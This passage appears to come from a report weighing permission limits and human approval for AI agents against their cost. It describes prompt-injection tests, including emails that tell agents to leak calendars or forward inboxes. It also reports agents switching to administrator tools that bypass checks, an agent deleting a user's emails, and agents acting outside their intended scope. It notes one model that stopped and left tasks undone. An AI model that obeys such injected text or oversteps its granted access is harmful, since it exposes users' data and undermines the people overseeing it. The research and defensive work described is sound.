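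Claude Code lets users combine the two approaches. A developer can leave Auto mode on and add a rule that requires a prompt before any command that deploys code. If that produces two prompts a day instead of 200, the developer has time to spend five minutes on each. At $60 an hour, each review costs $5. If a bad deployment would cost $20,000 and a careful reviewer stops half of them, the reviews save more than they cost when more than 1 deployment in 2,000 is bad. The prompt should also show the effect of the deployment, because even in five minutes a developer can't judge a command whose consequences are hidden in another file.

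## Laboratory tests of agents with restricted tools

Companies rarely know how much a limit hinders their agents, because they don't do the same work both with and without it. Researchers can make this comparison using simulated mailboxes and bank accounts. They run an agent on a set of ordinary tasks, first without the limit and then with it. Then they hide an attack in the material the agent reads, repeat both runs and count how often the attack succeeds.

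Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without a limit and 72 with it, and the limit cuts the success rate of attacks from 40% to 1%. If the agent lost those eight tasks to false denials, and an employee paid $60 an hour takes ten minutes to finish each one, the limit costs $80 per 100 tasks, or 80 cents a task. If a successful attack does $2,000 of damage, the limit saves an average of $780 per attempted attack, so it pays for itself if more than about 1 task in 975 contains an attack. A laboratory test can't measure how often attacks occur in deployment, because the researchers plant the attacks themselves.

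Many researchers run these comparisons on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, calendars, files, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. In a typical test, a user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team lead, but one of the emails tells the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see what the agent did, so no language model has to judge the result. The completion and attack figures are only meaningful together, because an agent that refuses to open any email will never leak the calendar but won't produce a summary either.

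### Written policies on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a written policy between the agent and its tools. The policy lists the calls the agent may make, including the permitted recipients or amounts, and ordinary software blocks everything else. A language model writes the policy and revises it during the task. In the version from May 2026, the researchers illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

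1. The policy initially allows only a search for that email, because nobody yet knows what the list contains.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up the Slack account and post messages. A solver, a program that compares the two policies logically, finds that the new one allows more, so it needs approval.
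3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the policy so that the agent can post only to that account. This change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for this and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver flags the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.
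5. The agent posts the summary and finishes the task.

On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained useful in both tests, and that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

That 6% is a share of updates, not tasks. If each task involves five updates, an approver would face about three requests in every ten tasks, far fewer than if they had to approve every action. A company can have the software refuse every expansion, but then the agent can't get past the first step of Alice's list. If the software approves every expansion, an attacker who fools the policy model gets the tool they want. A human approver can tell a legitimate request from an attacker's if requests are rare enough that they keep reading them.

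The policy also does little to restrict the content of a permitted message. In the example, the agent may post any text to the user's Slack account, so a malicious email could still insert a false claim into the summary.

### Permissions derived from the task

Most online services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on a user's account without learning the password. An OAuth permission usually covers every action of a given type, such as all transfers. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs only two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can reach. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving agents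 a small amount of permanent access and a budget for temporary extensions, but they haven't tested the idea.

MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to choose the smallest sufficient set of permissions automatically. It works out which permissions include others, then uses a cost score to choose among the remaining options. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one best answer. For example, an agent might find a document either by reading the titles of every file or by reading one folder in full. Neither permission includes the other, so which one counts as "least" privilege depends on how someone scored them.

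Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that choosing better among existing permissions won't solve the problem. A permission to transfer up to $500 would still let an agent pay $499 when the user asked for $100. Their system, PAuth, authorises only the particular actions that a task requires. Suppose a user with accounts at two banks asks an agent to "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account":

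1. The user submits the task, and the banks receive its text as well as the agent.
2. Chase uses its own language model to translate the task into a formula for the payment it should expect, which is the Citi balance divided by four, paid to Citi.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $400 in a signed record that the agent can't alter.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 and presents the record. Chase checks the request against its formula and makes the payment. If the agent had asked for $101, or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user first.

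The researchers tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks, most of them based on AgentDojo, and on 634 calls they had altered, for example by changing the amount or the recipient. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. Under ordinary OAuth permissions, every call with an altered amount or recipient went through.

PAuth had no false denials in 100 tasks, but the true rate for similar tasks could still be as high as about 3%. The rate for less carefully worded tasks is harder to guess, because Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. Users of Claude Code often give vaguer instructions, such as "clean up the PR", from which no bank or server could derive a precise formula. PAuth also requires every service involved to adopt it and run a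 language model, and the user has to be willing to show each service the task.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers wrote the permitted actions for each task by hand, which avoids the translation problem. The paper compares a broad credential with three narrower arrangements under those permissions. This is a cleaner test of whether the restrictions hold, but it leaves out the work of deciding what the agent may do, which a company would have to pay someone to do.

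### CaMeL and the cost of planning in advance

An earlier design, CaMeL, made the loss in task completion easy to see. One language model writes a short program for the whole task using only the user's request, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a new step. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. The software uses that record to decide whether to allow each tool call, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes.

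*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. One difficulty is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the user asks the agent to carry out Alice's to-do list, the planning model has to write the program before the agent has read the list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this rigidity as good for security but a problem when the original plan is wrong and the agent can't replace it. The paper also warns that a fixed plan doesn't remove malicious content from the data the agent handles. An agent that planned to email a report to the chief executive will still send it if an attacker has tampered with the report.

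Later systems have tried to recover the lost tasks. Progent lets the agent's permissions change as it learns more, but someone must approve each expansion. PAuth's perfect score and CaMeL's 77% measure different things. PAuth's score shows that the services accepted the actions each task required, while CaMeL's is also lowered by tasks the agent failed for other reasons. Even with no protection, the agent failed 16% of tasks.

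### Showing only the tools the next step needs

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, withhold tools for part of a task instead of permanently. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, needs a written record of what information each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and, for a risky tool, what confirmation must come first. Before each step, software looks for a route from the current state to the user's goal, preferring routes with fewer risky tools. It then shows the agent only the tools for the next step.

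If a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget, for example, the agent first sees a tool for searching the mailbox, then one for reading the email, then one for writing a draft. The sending tool appears last, and only if a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user only wants a summary, the sending tool never appears.

The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing tools, using 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. They replaced the language model with a simple program that followed every malicious instruction if the necessary tool was visible to it. This made the test deliberately harsh, because a real model would sometimes refuse.

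| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible at each step, on average | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 26 | 100% |
| Ten closest keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool that could run at that point | 100% | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next step only, no risk check | 100% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Next step only, with risk check | 100% | 0.18 | 0% |

The keyword search hid about nine in ten of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks. An attacker needs only one suitable tool, so a short tool list is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

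The researchers repeated the last two rows with seven real language models. The rate of successful attacks again fell from 25% to zero, and every model completed all the tasks that needed a risky tool. The risk check made the models process about 17% more text, because the agent sometimes needed an extra step to get a confirmation. But gating reduced the text needed to describe the tools by about 95% compared with showing all 100. AI companies usually charge by the amount of text, so this kind of limit could save money.

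The results also show why false denials need their own measure. When the researchers set the penalty for risky tools too low, the software kept choosing a short route through a tool it couldn't authorise, and the agent got stuck. The agent still completed 89% of all tasks, but it failed half of those that needed a risky tool, which are probably the tasks a company would most want an agent to do.

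These figures come from a test that Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote themselves, and they haven't yet tried the method on AgentDojo. The 25% comes from the dangerous shortcut they built into 20 of the 80 attack tasks. When they let malicious text forge the confirmations, the attack success rate rose back to 25%. Some of the confirmations are also weak. In their list of tools, reading an email is enough to approve deleting it, which would have done little to protect someone like Yue, whose agent had read her inbox before it started deleting messages. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a tool once the software has made it available.

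### Whether models choose the weaker tool

Companies would need fewer of these controls if models chose the least powerful suitable tool on their own. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered the agent three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful, and any of the six could do the job. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a busy server, but a second call would succeed. The agent had five turns.

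In one scenario, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent tried the normal enrolment tool and received an error message with an instruction to retry. It then switched to an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks, although the normal tool would have worked on a second try and two other ordinary tools were available.

Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in over 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made even the better models more likely to use a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but did so after one failed attempt in 13 and after two in 35.

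A false denial also reaches the agent as an error, so if a company blocks one tool by mistake and leaves a more powerful one available, the agent might use the powerful one instead. The errors in these scenarios had nothing to do with permissions, so the study doesn't show how often that would happen. But the agents that got around restrictions on government and university websites suggest this concern is realistic.

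### Training, instructions and labels

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't seem to teach it restraint with tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Both became much better at refusing, but one model's unnecessary use of powerful tools fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5% of scenarios, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The researchers trained models on examples of agents retrying ordinary tools, then rewarded the models for finishing tasks without powerful ones. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. However, in both the training scenarios and the test, ordinary tools failed once and then worked. The model may partly have learned that a second attempt succeeds, which isn't always true outside the laboratory.

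An instruction is cheaper than training. Yang and colleagues found that telling models to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less so as errors accumulated. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the 544 scenarios in October with eight models. They tested the same instruction, a label on each tool that rated its power from 1 to 10, and both together. These were the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most:

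| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task | Completed it with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate at which the model used a powerful tool too early, but mostly because it tried all three ordinary tools once before using a powerful one anyway. The first column of results therefore makes the labels look more effective than they were. The instruction told the model to retry, so it more often finished the task with an ordinary tool. The combination worked best for this model. It almost halved the use of powerful tools with a modest drop of 5.6 percentage points in the completion rate, although the model still used a powerful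 tool in nearly two scenarios in five.

The improvement depended on the labels being about power. When Parkinson and colleagues labelled the tools with typical response times instead, no model became significantly more careful, and two became less careful. Much of the benefit remained when they replaced 30% of the power ratings with random numbers, which they tested on two models. This means the ratings needn't be perfect, but also that a model may act on a false rating, so a company shouldn't let a tool's supplier write the label.

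A low rate of risky actions can be misleading if a model also completes few tasks, as happened with two other models. With labels, Llama-3.1-8B's use of powerful tools fell from 12.9% to 3.9% of scenarios, but its task completion also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%. After an error it often called tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. Stopping is sensible if the tools are really broken, but in these scenarios a second attempt would have worked, so stopping left most of the tasks for a person to do.

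The rates also vary between studies. Yang and colleagues reported unnecessary use of powerful tools in 55.9% of scenarios for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% for the same model, possibly because they ran it differently. One published score is therefore not enough for a company to choose a model.

### Where the laboratory differs from the office

Tests on short tasks understate the problem of false denials. If a limit blocks 1 in 200 legitimate calls, an agent that makes five calls has about a 2.5% chance of meeting a false denial, while one that makes 200 has about a 63% chance. An agent that codes overnight may make hundreds of calls, and one false denial could waste the whole session if nobody is awake to correct it.

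The tools in these tests are also unusually few and clearly described. Yang and colleagues gave agents six tools at a time, and their reviewers discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tools were more powerful. In the remaining scenarios, many tool descriptions make the difference obvious, for example by mentioning that a tool bypasses validation. By contrast, Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 tools in public collections, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents are likely to do worse with tools that have vague descriptions or overlapping functions.

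AgentDojo's designers acknowledged that their original attacks were relatively simple. An attacker who knows a company's policy can look for something it permits. The benchmark's ordinary tasks may be too simple as well. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. This makes it a harder test of a limit, because blocking every outside instruction would stop attacks but also prevent the agent from following, for example, a shop's returns procedure.

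These studies provide the least information about staff time. Sharma and colleagues point out that users don't have to approve each call with PAuth, and the researchers' figures allow a rough estimate of the time saved. Of their 100 tasks, 26 needed at least five calls and another 18 needed three or four, so approving every call in those 44 tasks would take at least 184 decisions. That would take about 25 minutes at eight seconds per decision, the speed of the participants in Yan's study of simulated approvals.

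Setting up a limit also takes time. In the causal gating study, two people assigned risk levels to the 100 tools, and somebody also had to record what each tool needs and produces. At ten minutes per tool, 100 tools would take a company almost 17 hours, not counting updates. Parkinson and colleagues had a language model draft labels for 3,264 tools, which is much faster, but an independent reviewer who checked 150 of the tools disagreed with 18% of the model's classifications.

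A company can measure some of this itself before it enforces a new limit. For two weeks, it could log what the limit would have blocked while letting the agent continue under the existing safeguards. An employee could then check 100 of the logged actions and count the legitimate ones. At two minutes each, this would take less than three and a half hours, and the result would reflect the company's own tools and tasks.

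## Firms under pressure to automate decisions

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in pull requests merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Human code review is an approval step, and the study shows what happened to it when the amount of code awaiting review tripled.

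### One company's order to double output

In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. AI may not explain the whole increase, because output was rising across the company. The study therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started to use AI, with colleagues' output in the same month as the benchmark. At the level of use the company had reached by April, AI use was associated with a 46% increase in output. Anthropic claims a smaller increase, 25%, for Auto mode, but the two figures measure different changes.

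The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and productive developers may use it more. Estimates of the average effect of starting to use AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The researchers found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They could not measure how useful the extra code was.

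He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average, because the company put no cap on spending on AI tools, encouraged experiments and had many new code repositories. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by about 44%. In older ones the increase was about 12%, which could be due to chance. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

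Pull requests grew faster than the company's reviewers could handle. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company closed most of the gap with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
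| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern in the company's records, but the pattern doesn't prove that reviewers had stopped reading, since a correct change may need no comment.

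The lost reviews caused no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some of the best evidence for the argument that the burden of many approval steps outweighs the protection they give. But He and colleagues had no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the code would be to maintain, and some of those problems take longer to appear than the study lasted.

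Other organisations' records show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI-written pull requests, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

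### Why faster production makes approval dearer

When an agent speeds up the work, an approval step takes up a larger share of the total time, even if each review takes as long as before. Suppose a developer needs four hours to write a change and a colleague needs 20 minutes to review it. The review takes up about 8% of the total time, so removing it would save little. If an agent cuts the writing to 20 minutes, the review takes up half of the total, and removing it would double the speed. The company then has a much stronger reason to drop the review, even though the change is no safer than before.

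Waiting adds to this cost, because a queue grows quickly as reviewers approach their limit. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard formula for the average time from submission to approval is

T = 1 / (m − a)

where m is the number of changes a reviewer can handle in a day and a is the number that arrive. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each change can handle 24 in an eight-hour day. If 18 arrive, the average time to approval is a sixth of a day, or 80 minutes. If 23 arrive, it is a full working day. An increase of 28% in the number of changes has made everyone wait six times as long.

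This changes the break-even test from the first section. At $60 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $20. If each hour of delay costs the company another $5, the total comes to about $27 per change in the quiet period and $60 in the busy one. Suppose each bad change does $2,000 of damage and reviewers stop half of them. Review then pays for itself if more than about 1 change in 37 is bad in the quiet period, or about 1 in 17 in the busy one.

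He and colleagues observed this kind of queue. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the changes that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from the first piece of code to the merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this queue.

A company in this position could hire more reviewers or have its agents produce less. It could also do what He and colleagues recommend, which is to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. Without that decision, a dangerous change may skip review merely because it arrived on a busy day.

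### What firms say about their agents

Most of the figures on how firms limit their agents come from companies that sell security products and benefit if customers think their agents are out of control. Illumio, for example, sells software that limits the spread of cyberattacks. Help Net Security reported that in Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. The figure doesn't distinguish between filing a support ticket and changing a firewall, so it doesn't show how much risk this added.

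In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action an agent took. And 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Most thought that limiting AI's access mattered more than predicting every threat, but only about a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

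The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) found a similar gap when it surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. According to Cequence, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. About a third checked an agent's authority when it tried to act, while 21.3% relied on standing permissions.

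In the same survey, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. Probably 29.2% of all respondents suffered a measurable effect, such as a data leak or financial loss. IT Brew gives that figure as a share of the 65%, but Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that another 35.6% caught the problem before it did material harm, and the two figures add up to about 65%. Some of these incidents may have happened in trials, because the sample included firms that were still evaluating agents, according to TechInformed. Even if EMA had chosen the firms at random, a sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

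*AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who’s Governing Them?* is a survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States by JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access. A quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier, as one of JumpCloud's co-founders wrote in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*. Over the same six months, the share that allowed such actions without any human review rose from 11% to 26%. Another 44% relied on a review after the action.

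JumpCloud calls these trends only "directional", because the questions, the answer options and the mix of firms changed between the surveys. The earlier figures match those in JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), which had 261 respondents. That report also gives the share using human approval as 52% in the United States and 64% in Britain, which can't average to 40%, so JumpCloud must have counted the answers in more than one way. The change in the mix of firms does support a real decline. In the earlier survey, firms that were still testing agents required approval more often than firms that relied on them for critical work, and the later sample had fewer firms with agents in production, which should have pushed the figure up.

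JumpCloud's press release, *New Study* (2026), claimed in its headline that most organisations had "abandoned" human oversight. This overstates the results, unless every review after the action was done without a person.

Surveys from outside the security industry are scarcer. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals in the field. According to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*, 36% of organisations required human approval for most AI-generated actions, and 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in an emergency. Deloitte, which sells advice on AI governance, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries and found that 21% considered their organisation's governance of agents mature.

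By contrast, the security vendor Darktrace reports that most firms limit AI's freedom to act in their security operations, the teams that detect and respond to attacks. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 70% let AI act only with human approval and 14% let it take some actions independently. The survey drew on 1,540 respondents in late 2025.

| Survey | Respondents | What the figure measures | Share |
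|---|---|---|---|
| JumpCloud, earlier survey | 261 | Human review before high-risk actions | 40% |
| JumpCloud, 2026 survey | 800 | Human review before high-risk actions | 25% |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 | Human approval for most AI-generated actions | 36% |
| Darktrace | 1,540 | AI in security operations acts only with approval | 70% |

Approving most actions takes more work than approving only risky ones, so ISACA's figure should be lower than JumpCloud's latest one, but it is higher. The surveys' wording and choice of respondents seem to affect the figures at least as much as any real change does. The surveys are good evidence that many firms let AI act without prior approval, but they don't reliably measure how fast the practice is spreading.

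### How a read-only role grows

Firms that give an agent broad access rarely plan to. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a "Reader" role because it's quick and the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires permission to make changes. The team then grants broader access than it intended instead of designing a new role.

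Suppose the agent looks for faults in a company's cloud servers. After two months of accurate reports, the team wants it to restart servers that have stopped responding. A narrow role would let it do only that, while a general editing role would also let it delete the database next to those servers. The agent restarts servers equally well with either role, so nobody notices the difference until something goes wrong.

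Engineers are tempted to grant the broader role because it saves them time. If an engineer needs two hours to design and test a narrow role but two minutes to assign a general one, a company with 50 agents whose jobs each change four times a year would save nearly 400 hours a year, worth about $24,000. Each team gets its share of that saving at once, while the whole company bears the risk. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that organisations don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

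Pilot projects are another source of excess access. According to Microsoft, the fastest way to create long-term risk is to give an agent an owner or administrator role to get a pilot working, then never narrow it. JumpCloud's co-founder adds that an agent may inherit the permissions of the employee who created it and keep them after that employee changes jobs. EMA found that firms had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, and SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that many of these pilots had received production access and credentials that nobody fully removed.

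Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's permanent role small and adding temporary permissions that end with the task. It also recommends separate roles for reading and changing, and a new approval whenever the agent's work changes materially. Expiry dates add work, however. If 50 agents each hold four extra permissions that last 90 days, someone has to make about 800 renewal decisions a year, which takes about 67 hours at five minutes each. A forgotten renewal can also stop an agent in the middle of legitimate work. If the person responsible renews everything by habit, the firm still has approval fatigue, but over the agent's permissions instead of its actions.

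### Officials who disagree about constant human involvement

Public agencies face a similar choice with less money. Two American officials took different positions on it at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies with fewer resources and limited contractor support could keep a person involved at every step. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to employees. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop".

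Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges and said he would not give an agent his own access rights. He also relied on continuous monitoring of networks and tools. Phogat did not say whether being in the loop means approving each action or supervising the work as a whole, so the two may disagree less than it seems.

The strongest point in Rojas's favour is that approval takes staff time for every action, while narrow access takes it mainly at the start. If an agency's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each approval takes eight seconds, the agency needs about 22 hours of staff time a day, or nearly three full-time employees. With twice as many actions, it needs nearly six. Maintaining a read-only credential takes the same work however often the agent uses it.

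Narrow access can't replace judgment when the right and wrong actions need the same permission. An agent that decides applications for farm aid, for example, needs permission to reject them, and no credential can allow only the correct rejections. Monitoring might reveal a mistake later, but by then a farmer may have missed the planting season. Phogat's position is more convincing for decisions like these, if the agency has enough staff for the reviewer to read each application. If it doesn't, it could let the agent approve clear cases and refer every proposed rejection to a person.

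Immuta, which sells software for controlling access to data, lets employees build agents, but each agent must pass a review before they can publish it, according to its head of security, Michael Scott, in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. The company also reviews every new connection to another system. It decided during early testing that it needed more control, and paid for a platform to run the agents and for continuing staff training.

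Scott did not say what this cost or how long employees wait for a review. There seems to be no public case of a named organisation that kept such a limit and reported its cost. This makes the debate one-sided, because a company can easily count the pull requests it gains by removing a review, but no one records the accidents that a review prevented. Except in fields such as finance, where supervision duties apply, firms mostly decide for themselves whether to keep such limits, without knowing how many accidents the limits prevent.

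### When staff go around a limit

OpenAI warns that strict controls can drive employees to less governed tools. This is the main practical argument against making limits as tight as possible. Suppose a company's limits remove 90% of the risk from its approved agent, but are so inconvenient that 15% of the work moves to a tool with no limits. If that tool is as risky as the unrestricted agent, 23.5% of the original risk remains. Looser limits that removed only 80% of the risk but drove nobody away would leave 20%.

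Workarounds also change the kind of risk. An employee who uses a chatbot on a personal account may paste customer records into it, and the company then has no log of what was shared. The chatbot usually can't pay the company's suppliers or change its production systems, but if the employee connects it to a work mailbox, it may be able to send messages, which the company doesn't let its own agent do.

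Unapproved use is common, with 61% of organisations in a JumpCloud survey reporting it, according to MacTech's *Study shows widening gap between AI maturity and AI readiness* (2026). The survey doesn't show that strict limits caused it. Employees may use their own tools because they prefer them, because the company offers none or because nobody told them not to. OpenAI sells agents and gains when customers restrict them less, so its warning needs better evidence than OpenAI gives. A company could test the warning by checking whether unapproved use rises after it tightens a limit.

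OpenAI suggests making limits easier to work with instead of removing them. When an agent needs more access than its task allows, it should pause and request a decision, and the people who run it should be able to see which limit stopped it and what would justify an exception. FINOS advises keeping refusal messages short so that an agent can't learn how to get around them. A company can follow both recommendations by sending the details to the employees who run the agent and only a brief refusal to the agent itself.

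Requests for exceptions also provide some of the missing information about cost. If staff ask for the same exception 40 times in a month and a careful reviewer grants 39, the limit is probably too tight for that task, and the firm could loosen it for that task alone. OpenAI recommends expanding an agent's access only as teams gain evidence that its existing limits work. A firm that records these requests and the reviewers' decisions can loosen a limit based on what the reviewers found, not just because the queue has grown too long.
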